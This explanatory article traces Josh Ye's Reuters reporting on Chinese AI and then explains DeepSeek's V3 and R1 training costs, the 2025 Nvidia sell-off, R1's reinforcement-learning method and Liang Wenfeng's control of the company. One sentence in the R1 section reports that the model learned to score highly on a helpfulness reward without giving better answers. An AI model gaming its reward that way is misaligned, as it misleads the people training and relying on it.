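# Josh Ye and Reuters' coverage of DeepSeek

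## Did Josh Ye cover DeepSeek for Reuters?

No known Reuters story about the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek carries the name of Josh Ye, a former Reuters reporter who wrote about China's internet and games companies from Hong Kong. His last traceable bylines date from about May or June 2024, half a year before DeepSeek became famous around the world in January 2025. By 2025 he was doing public relations for an esports company. He had probably left Reuters before its coverage of DeepSeek began, but the date of his departure is unknown.

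DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had co-founded the fund in 2015. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own), in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when the company was "just over a year old" (Rai and Purnell, 2025, *What is China's DeepSeek*). The two models "sent tremors through markets" (Zegart and Johnston, 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*), largely because DeepSeek's account of its costs suggested that good AI might need far fewer expensive chips than American companies were buying. The models also surprised people in China, where the AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025)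 in *DeepSeek*.

V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the models, though the training data may stay private. R1 is also a reasoning model, so DeepSeek trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

A byline is the named credit on a story, either at the top or in a closing "Reporting by" line. Reuters is a news agency that sells its stories to other outlets, so much of the evidence about Ye comes from syndicated copies, which are Reuters stories that other outlets have republished, sometimes shortened or without the reporters' names.

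### Ye's career and the missing date

Ye joined Reuters from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. At Reuters he covered video games and the big consumer internet companies, chiefly Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba. AI became part of his beat in early 2023, when those companies began trying to build Chinese versions of ChatGPT.

He then moved into the games industry, which had been part of his beat. An interview in Telum Media's *Telum Talks To* series introduces him as head of communications at Hero Esports, a tournament organiser, and says he had spent his early career at Reuters covering the rise of esports. The interview is undated and doesn't say when he changed jobs. It probably dates from 2025, because Ye mentions that the Esports World Cup, first held in 2024, is in its second year. The company took the name Hero Esports only in October 2024, according to the Media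 OutReach Newswire press release *VSPO, the largest esports company in Asia, announces new CEO* (2024), but Ye could have joined while it was still VSPO.

So he left between the late spring of 2024 and the interview in 2025. V3 and R1 both came out in that period, so these dates don't settle whether he covered them. Liam Mo and Casey Hall wrote Reuters' story on Tencent's second-quarter results in August 2024, which was a routine story for anyone on Ye's beat. That alone proves little, because reporters take holidays and swap shifts, but together with the lack of any later byline, it makes a departure around the summer of 2024 the best guess. The interview is much better evidence that he didn't cover later stories, such as the one Reuters ran in April 2026 on a preview of DeepSeek's V4 model, because he had changed careers by then.

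### What he reported on Chinese AI

Ye's AI reporting began with China's response to ChatGPT. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot, did not let people in mainland China or Hong Kong open accounts. In *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, Ye (2023) described how they got access anyway through virtual private networks, foreign phone numbers and dozens of unofficial bots on the messaging app WeChat. At least one bot charged 9.99 yuan (about $1.47) for 20 questions. Reuters also asked ChatGPT and a WeChat bot built on it for thoughts on President Xi Jinping. ChatGPT's answer included a range of views, while the bot returned a message that the conversation broke the rules.

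In the same story, Will Duan, founder of the Shenzhen app company Proximai, judged ChatGPT at least a generation more powerful than China's language systems, though weaker in some respects. He still wanted a domestic alternative because a Chinese product would more easily satisfy Chinese regulators. Baidu and Alibaba were already testing possible alternatives.

That same month, Ye also reported in *China's Tencent establishes team to develop ChatGPT-like product* that Tencent had formed a team to build a chatbot called HunyuanAide on its own Hunyuan model. The story cited two unnamed people and confirmed an earlier report by the Chinese outlet 36kr, which Ye credited. Tencent said only that it was researching the technology. Neither story could have mentioned DeepSeek, because Liang founded it later that year.

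Ye's reporting on chips came closer to what later became the DeepSeek story. In 2022 the US government barred Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use, from selling its two most advanced chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a reduced version of its H100 chip that it made for China to comply with the export rules. (Washington later banned sales of the H800 to China too.) Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), for which Ye shared credit with Stephen Nellis and Jane Lee in San Francisco, explains what Nvidia had reduced.

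One part of the US rules capped a chip's ability to do extremely precise arithmetic, which matters for military supercomputing and much less for language models. The other limited how fast chips could pass data to one another, which does affect AI because a large model does not fit on a single chip and developers have to spread it over many, often thousands. Reuters saw a specification sheet that listed the H800's chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with a peak of 900 for the H100. The copy in the Taipei Times (2023) gives the same figures.

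Industry experts told Reuters that the limit would make some AI tasks take 10% to 30% longer and could double some costs. One unnamed source said that, at worst, a company would spend $20 million on a training run instead of $10 million, which was no obstacle for Alibaba or Baidu. Tencent expected the H800 to cut the training time of its largest system from 11 days to four, since even the slowed chip was better than what it had before. Naveen Rao, head of the startup MosaicML, said developers could get around the limit "algorithmically". The reporters added that AI researchers were also trying to make their models smaller, and smaller models need fewer chips and less traffic between them. Cade Daniel, an engineer at another startup, said the restriction would have had much more impact if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger, as it had two years earlier.

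The reporting holds up well. DeepSeek later said that it had trained V3 on H800s, and its engineers put much of their effort into working around the chips' slow links. Still, the 2023 story is about companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, and a reader would not have guessed from it that a hedge fund's offshoot would provide the strongest evidence for its point.

The banned chips were also on sale. For *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) visited the Huaqiangbei electronics district in Shenzhen, where two vendors offered small numbers of A100s, one of the two banned types, at $20,000 each, double the usual price. The reporters spoke to ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China, who mostly bought surplus from shipments to big American firms or imported chips through companies registered locally in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore.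 Only one of the ten could get the newer H100.

These quantities were tiny compared with what a large developer needs. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s. The vendors' customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers. Ye and colleagues showed that chips were getting past the controls, but could not estimate how many were reaching China in total. Charlie Chai, an analyst they quoted, expected Washington to tighten enforcement only once China had caught up significantly.

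Ye also covered AI regulation in China, where companies need approval before they can offer a generative AI service to the public. In July 2023, Ye reported in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products* that the government had published "interim" rules, which were softer in tone than an earlier draft and would take effect on 15 August. In January 2024, Ye cited Chinese state-backed media in *China approves over 40 AI models for public use*, reporting that more than 40 models had been approved in the first six months of approvals, including 14 in the latest batch. By April the total was 117.

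That last number comes from Reuters' *Baidu says AI chatbot 'Ernie Bot' has attracted 200 million users*, of 16 April 2024, the latest of his AI stories with a clear credit. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the chatbot had roughly doubled its users since December and had 85,000 business clients. Ye also reported that AIcpb.com, a site that tracks visits to AI services, had counted 14.9 million visits to Ernie Bot in March, compared with 1.86 billion to ChatGPT. The site counted 12.6 million visits to Kimi, a chatbot from the year-old startup Moonshot AI, up 321.6% in one month. The story does not mention DeepSeek, and in the spring of 2024 a reporter on this beat would single out Moonshot as the young company threatening Baidu.

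### The price war of May 2024

The one earlier time Ye might have reported on DeepSeek was in May 2024, when it released a model called V2 at a very low price. Within weeks, China's largest technology companies were cutting their own prices.

Ye had covered an earlier round of price cuts. On 29 February 2024, Alibaba's cloud computing arm lowered the prices of more than 100 products by an average of 20% and up to 55%, hoping to win over AI developers. Reuters' *Alibaba Cloud announces steepest price cut in race for AI customers* (2024) appears without a byline in Pakistan's Express Tribune, but DealStreetAsia, a business news site, lists the story under Ye's name.

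The cuts in May were much larger, and this time they applied to the language models themselves. Mo and Baptista reported on 21 May, in *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models*, that Alibaba had cut some prices by up to 97%. Its Qwen-Long model went from 0.02 yuan to 0.0005 yuan per 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill usage). Hours later Baidu made two of its models free for business users. ByteDance had started the week before with a model priced 99.3% below the industry average, and KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* notes that Alibaba's new price was lower still, at 0.5 yuan per million tokens against ByteDance's 0.8. On 22 May Baptista reported, in *Tencent and iFlytek enter China's AI language model price war*, that those two companies had cut prices too. Tencent made the "lite" version of its model free and cut the price of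 the stronger versions by 50% to 88%.

Neither Reuters story names Ye or mentions DeepSeek. Judging by his last bylines, Ye was probably still at the agency, so his name is more likely missing because of who was on shift in Beijing than because he had changed jobs. Reuters presented the price war as a contest among giants, as did Fortune (2024), which described China's biggest tech companies as almost giving their models away. DeepSeek, a small company that had just released a cheap model, did not fit that description, and few people in Chinese AI were talking about it anyway.

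### Who wrote the DeepSeek stories, and how names go missing

Other reporters are credited with Reuters' main DeepSeek stories. Eduardo Baptista, one of the two reporters on the price war, wrote the January 2025 profile of Liang. Baptista, Ethan Wang and Che Pan reported on the April 2026 preview of V4. These credits are less well documented than those on Ye's own stories. For example, in the copy of the profile, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025), on the website of the American investment firm Fidelity, the closing credit breaks off after "Reporting by". The name of the province where Liang grew up is also missing, so software probably removed the names, rather than an editor trying to hide the author.

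Reporters' names often disappear when other sites republish Reuters stories. The Indian site ThePrint ends its copy of the Ernie Bot story with "Reporting by Josh Ye", while China Daily's *Baidu says AI chatbot 'Ernie Bot' has attracted 200m users* (2024) has the same text under "By Agencies". ThePrint names Mo and Baptista on the story of 21 May, but the Business Standard's version, Reuters' *Chinese tech giants cut prices of language models* (2024), credits only the agency. A blog that reposted the H800 story kept its last lines, which show Ye's part in it.

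Credits for smaller contributions are even easier to lose. Reuters names people who helped with a story at the end, as it did with Fanny Potkin and David Shepardson in its story on the underground chip market, and outlets that trim a story tend to cut from the bottom. If Ye had made a few calls for someone else's DeepSeek story, his name could have been cut.

The failure to find a DeepSeek story by Ye is weaker evidence than a leaving date would be, because a search through syndicated copies can miss a story that exists, and nobody knows how many it misses. Each empty search makes a missed byline somewhat less likely but can't rule one out. A dated notice that Ye had left Reuters before December 2024 would rule out staff reporting by him on V3 and R1, however incomplete the copies are.

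## How cheap were V3 and R1, and why did share prices fall?

DeepSeek says the final training of V3 cost about $5.6 million, and the further training that produced R1 cost about $0.3 million. Both figures are believable as the cost of chip time alone, but they leave out the research that came first. Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 partly because they feared that cheap training would reduce chip sales, but sales rose sharply over the following year.

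### The market fall of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024. Within days, the South China Morning Post quoted Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, calling the company "the biggest dark horse" in open-source language models. DeepSeek released its phone app on 10 January 2025 and R1 later that month.

On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's researchers had trained V3 on H800s for less than $6 million, and that others had since disputed this. The copies on the Pakistani site Geo.tv and on Free Malaysia Today don't name a reporter.

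Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported the same day, in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, that Nvidia's shares fell $24.20 to close at $118.42. The drop of just under 17% took $593 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

Other published figures differ but don't conflict. Another version of the Reuters story gives $592.7 billion, the same number before rounding. McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (Fortune, 2025) rounds it further, and the 15% fall in its photo caption reflects Monday morning's price. *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (Reuters, 2025) gives more than $1 trillion, which is the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI.

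The losses fit the explanation investors gave. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success could mean "less demand for chips" and fewer power plants and large data centres. Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%, and the power company Vistra fell 28.3%, both more than Nvidia. Microsoft, which buys chips and would save money if it needed fewer of them, fell only 2.1%.

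The timing is odder, because DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that they had been writing about the company for months and that only the hype was new. The best guess is that R1 and the app made investors take the figure seriously. R1 was competitive with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek advertised it as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use. Nvidia's shares were also vulnerable to a large fall, since they had risen 171% in 2024 and traded at 56 times earnings.

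Carew and colleagues wrongly gave 10 January as the launch date of V3, which was when the app launched. A reader of their story could easily think the cost claim was newer than it was.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's training time in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

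DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the total covers only the official training of V3. It leaves out salaries, earlier research, and trial runs to compare designs, algorithms and data.

The rental price also leaves out part of the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $2 an hour is an assumed rent that it never paid. Rent includes a share of a chip's purchase price, but only for the hours in use, while an owner has to buy the whole cluster up front and keep paying for it when it sits idle or runs a failed experiment. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the price of the company's 10,000 older A100 chips alone at close to $80 million. It is therefore unfair to compare $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on data centres, which they also use to run their models for customers.

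The exact rent matters much less. At $4 an hour the total would still be only about $11 million.

The number of GPU-hours is easy to test. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

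6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the number of operations by that figure gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The H800's ratings should be the same, since they don't depend on the features Nvidia reduced. DeepSeek's chips would then have run at 17% of the 8-bit rating, or 35% of the 16-bit one. That speed is believable, because V3's training used both formats and chips always lose time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, each chip would have needed to run at 1.7 times its 8-bit rating.

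This check can rule out an impossible claim but can't prove that a claim is true, because a company that had secretly used twice the hours it reported would also pass. V3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can count its parameters, but they can't verify that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### How the design saves computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters, and most of the saving comes from using only 37 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. This design is called a mixture of experts, and the experts are small sub-networks inside the model's layers. The model scores how well each expert matches a token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. Shared experts process every token.

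If V3 used all 671 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take about 18 times as much computation. This figure overstates the saving somewhat, because a model that used all its parameters would probably be better.

One problem with this design is that if the model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To even out the load, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score. The training software lowers the adjustment after any step in which the expert received too many tokens and raises it when the expert received too few.

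Moving data between chips was a harder problem. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and DeepSeek's engineers found that this would take about as long as the computation itself. They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets the chips move data for one batch of text while computing on another. They also limited each token to four servers, because links between servers were about a third as fast as links inside one. Naveen Rao had predicted this sort of algorithmic workaround in the 2023 Reuters story on the H800 that Ye worked on.

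V3's other well-known feature, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model uses the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, stores this with a little information about the token's position, and rebuilds what it needs from them.

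Most of that benefit comes when people use the model, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than it helps explain the $5.6 million training cost. It matters especially for a reasoning model such as R1, which may generate thousands of tokens before it answers.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 began as an experiment called R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3's base model, which had only been pre-trained. They improved it by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and rewarding what works. They did not first train it on examples of human reasoning because they suspected that these would limit what it could discover.

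The training repeated one loop for 10,400 steps:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each.
2. A program marks the answers. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs computer code against a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.
3. The program compares each answer with the other 15 to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
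4. The training software makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves memory and computation.

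On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also became much longer, although nobody had told it to write more. But they were hard to read, and some mixed Chinese and English.

To make R1, the more presentable version, Guo and colleagues returned to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the correct ones and added writing and other general material, for about 800,000 examples in all. They then trained the base model on those examples and ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the helpfulness reward only in the final 400 steps because the model learned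 to score highly on it without giving better answers.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It was behind o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

DeepSeek did not publish what R1 had cost until September 2025, when a revised version of the paper appeared in the journal Nature. The figure was $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour, and it starts from a base model that already existed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes this clear by putting it on top of the roughly $6 million for the base. DeepSeek's two papers together give this bill:

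| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Eduardo Baptista's Reuters story on the Nature paper, as republished by CTV News, does not mention the cost of the base model. It sets the $294,000 beside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. That compares the last stage of DeepSeek's work with the main stage of OpenAI's. About $5.9 million, which includes the base model, would have been a fairer figure and still strikingly low. Baptista also gave R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, which leaves out the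 198 hours that R1-Zero took on the same number of chips.

Fortune (2025) had made the opposite mistake in January. It reported that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but both figures were for V3.

### What the critics disputed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" in February 2025. He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training round, a fraction of the total (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). He was right that the figure wasn't the total cost, but DeepSeek had said so itself in December, so his complaint better fits the people who repeated the number without saying what it excluded. He also called Google's Gemini more efficient than DeepSeek's models but gave no figures.

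Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he suspected that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because US rules barred their sale to China, Sherwood News reported. He offered no evidence. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the US banned those too, in October 2023.

In June 2025, Reuters quoted a senior US official who accused DeepSeek of trying to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia (Martina and Nellis, 2025, *DeepSeek aids China's military, evades export ban*). The official also claimed that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, according to the copy at Air Freight News. 3DTested, a technology site that summarised the story, says three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s but far fewer than 50,000, and that Reuters could not verify any number. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek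 had used lawfully acquired H800s.

So DeepSeek probably had some restricted chips, but Wang's number is still a guess. Even if he was right, the arithmetic for V3 would not change, since 2,048 H800s could do the reported work in under two months. A hidden stock of H100s would mean that DeepSeek had spent far more on research than outsiders assumed, and that its success was weaker evidence against the export controls. DeepSeek admitted in the Nature paper's supplementary material that it owned A100s and had used them for early experiments on a smaller model.

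Internal Nvidia reporting repeats DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours but probably doesn't confirm it independently. In January 2026 Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported on a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar quoted the Nvidia reporting that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words are in the summary at the start of DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff probably copied the claim without checking it. The letter is better evidence that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek to train efficiently, at a time when, as Moolenaar accepted, there was no public sign that China's military used DeepSeek's models.

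The remaining accusation is that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. By February 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI in this way. Hassabis also thought DeepSeek had relied on some Western models, though he did not say which. If DeepSeek did this, its GPU-hour figures could still be accurate, but part of its models' quality would have come from work funded by other companies' much larger budgets.

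Guo and colleagues answered that the base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but they denied adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. This is plausible, since text written by ChatGPT was common on the web by 2024. But their answer covers only pre-training, and outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek has not released the data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also accused DeepSeek of distillation in February 2026. V3 and R1 were more than a year old by then, so the accusation is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained them.

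### Did cheap training reduce demand for chips?

In the week after the crash, Alphabet announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, and Sun and Mackenzie listed it among several large technology companies that had kept to their spending plans. In February 2026 Alphabet told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Nvidia's annual revenue, most of it from data-centre chips, rose from about $130 billion in the year to January 2025 to about $216 billion the following year. In his letter, Moolenaar called Nvidia the world's most valuable company.

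DeepSeek had shown that a company could train a given model with fewer chips, and investors wrongly predicted that the industry would therefore buy fewer. That would follow only if developers stopped once they had a model as good as V3. They can also use the savings to train a better one, and they need chips to serve every user of the finished product. Reasoning models need more chips to serve because their outputs are long.

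In testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the argument that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies. But he rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that powerful AI is possible without huge numbers of advanced chips.

The sellers of 27 January may still have acted reasonably, because a share price can fall when a bad outcome becomes more likely, even if it never arrives. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that day that the sell-off was an overreaction and a chance to buy. He was right, but his reasoning was poor. He thought DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centres. In fact, only the app ran on a phone, and the 671-billion-parameter model behind it needed a server full of data-centre chips.

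## Who controls DeepSeek, and how did China's government and industry respond?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. His hedge fund and his own fortune paid for its first three years. When he first took outside money, in 2026, he gave almost none of the new investors voting rights. China's government has praised the company and told it to avoid the press. State-owned investors have bought shares, but their combined stake is probably under 5%.

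### A hedge fund with a supercomputer

Liang grew up in a village in the southern province of Guangdong and studied engineering at Zhejiang University, where he and some classmates began testing computer trading during the 2008 financial crisis. He later started the fund High-Flyer with university friends. By 2021 all of its strategies used AI, so it already needed the same fast chips and skilled programmers as an AI laboratory.

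High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, according to a February 2025 Reuters story that The Sun Malaysia ran without a byline as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in*. The first cost about 200 million yuan. The second, Fire-Flyer II, cost about 1 billion and had around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. An executive said in 2020 that the fund was reinvesting 70% of its revenue in research, mostly on AI.

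A fund can afford this because it charges clients for managing their money. Suppose a fund manages 50 billion yuan, charges 1% a year and keeps a fifth of the profits. In a year when its investments gain 10%, it earns 500 million yuan in fees and 1 billion from its share of the profits. The total, 1.5 billion yuan, is more than High-Flyer spent on both clusters, though High-Flyer's actual terms may have been different. The owners can spend that income as they like, so Liang didn't have to show outside investors a product or even a plan for one.

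The income is unreliable, though. High-Flyer apologised to clients for its losses at the end of 2021, the year it built Fire-Flyer II, and a fund that loses money earns little beyond its basic fee. It was fortunate to have bought the chips by then, especially since the US banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022. One unnamed person told Reuters that Chinese securities regulators had asked why a trading firm needed so many chips but decided not to intervene.

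In April 2023, High-Flyer announced a new research group to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) and said it would not use the results to trade stocks. The group became DeepSeek that July.

### What former employees told Reuters

Liang had not spoken to the media since July 2024, so Eduardo Baptista's January 2025 profile of him for Reuters had to rely on older interviews for his views. For the February story, Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees, along with people in the fund industry who knew how the two companies worked. The main claims have quite different sources:

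| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Liang "gave us control and treated us as experts" | Benjamin Liu, a 26-year-old researcher who left in September 2024 |
| Liang had a flat management style in an earlier job | Zhou Chaoen, his boss there, speaking to Chinese state media |
| Staff usually worked eight-hour days | Two unnamed former employees |
| A senior data scientist at High-Flyer could earn 1.5 million yuan a year, when rivals rarely paid over 800,000 | An unnamed manager at a rival fund who knows Liang |
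| DeepSeek deliberately avoided spending heavily on apps | Liang, in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves |

Liang opened DeepSeek's Beijing office within walking distance of Tsinghua and Peking universities, and most of the staff were interns or recent graduates. Two former employees said the large A100 cluster helped attract them. Liu said it would appeal to researchers because they could use it to run large-scale experiments.

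This picture of a research laboratory is believable but flattering. Liu, the only former employee quoted by name, left before V3 and R1 came out. The salary figures are for the hedge fund rather than DeepSeek, although three people said both paid generously. The eight-hour day is the most surprising claim, since many Chinese technology companies are known for "996", working from 9am to 9pm six days a week. Two people's memories are weak evidence for it, and may not apply to the months after DeepSeek became famous.

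The story is less reliable on the technology. It describes multi-head latent attention as a way to process different aspects of information at once, but the ordinary multi-head attention in most language models also does this. DeepSeek added compression that saves memory.

### Why Liang took outside money

"Our problem has never been funding," Liang told Waves in July 2024. "It's the embargo on high-end chips." By May 2026 he was telling investors that DeepSeek could lose momentum without money to keep its best people and buy more computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). The Information, an American technology news site, attributed the change partly to alarm at DeepSeek over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

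DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang himself contributed around 20 billion yuan of that, according to one source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The same source valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), while Reuters gave roughly $52 billion.

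Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other outside investors invested on unusual terms. They put money into a partnership that Liang runs, which then invested in DeepSeek. They gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years, the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) reported. Only a national fund for AI invested directly and kept its votes. But state investors supplied only 2% of the round, or about 1 billion yuan, which would buy roughly 0.25% of a company worth 400 billion yuan.

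Liang controls DeepSeek, though published figures for his stake seem to conflict. TMTPost, citing company registration records, says he raised his personal holding from 1% to 34% before the round and had all the voting rights. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), says Bloomberg estimated that he owned about 78% after the round. Most likely, the 34% counts only the shares in his own name, and the 78% adds what he owns through High-Flyer and other entities.

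A second funding round followed in October. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for a total of $15 billion, nearly twice the original target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports almost $16 billion. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), summarizing that story, reports 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, with Tencent contributing 10 billion, as it had in the first round.

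State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27% of the money in this round. At TMTPost's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, their roughly 28 billion yuan would buy a little under 5% of DeepSeek. That is a big change from the first round, but far too small a stake to give them control, even if they can vote.

DeepSeek needed the money mainly for chips. TMTPost, citing foreign media, says the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. It had spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, against revenue of about 475 million. Its net loss was only just over 700 million, probably because accountants spread the cost of hardware over several years.

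Liang also plans to take DeepSeek public. In July the Wall Street Journal's sources expected the company to apply by the end of 2026 and to list in Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. It would use the STAR Market, the city's exchange for technology companies, where new rules allow AI startups to list before they make a profit. Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). CITIC then became a shareholder by investing in the October round.

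In July 2026 Reuters reported that Liang had told investors DeepSeek put developing AGI ahead of maximising profit and would probably keep its most advanced models open. The story, republished as The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai, which had a transcript of the four-hour meeting. Liang argued that a company can give its models away and still make money. He called computing power the biggest constraint and said DeepSeek would build its own large clusters.

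The founder has enough votes to keep to this plan, and investors who disliked it could have chosen not to invest. But "probably" does not commit him to it, and his control also lets him change his mind without consulting anyone.

### Praise and supervision from Beijing

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. State media presented Liang as the representative of the AI sector, ahead of the heads of much better-known companies. The invitation must have gone out before R1 made him famous abroad, so some officials had evidently noticed DeepSeek before most foreign investors did.

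On 17 February, Liang joined the heads of China's leading private companies at a symposium with President Xi Jinping in the Great Hall of the People. Official bodies were already adopting DeepSeek's models, and Reuters counted at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies that said they had deployed them. Alfred Wu, who studies Chinese policymaking in Singapore, told Reuters that Xi and Li had signalled their approval and "now everyone just endorses it". The number of deployments is therefore poor evidence of how useful the models were, because city governments had a political reason to announce them.

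A person familiar with official thinking told Reuters that the authorities were worried about too much hype, so they had instructed DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval and had asked Liang to keep a low profile. The claim rests on this single unnamed source, but it is consistent with Liang's long silence.

Beijing therefore has a good deal of influence that doesn't depend on owning shares. Regulators must approve the stock market listing, for example, and Chinese law requires companies to hand over data when the government asks.

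### Rivals adopt the models

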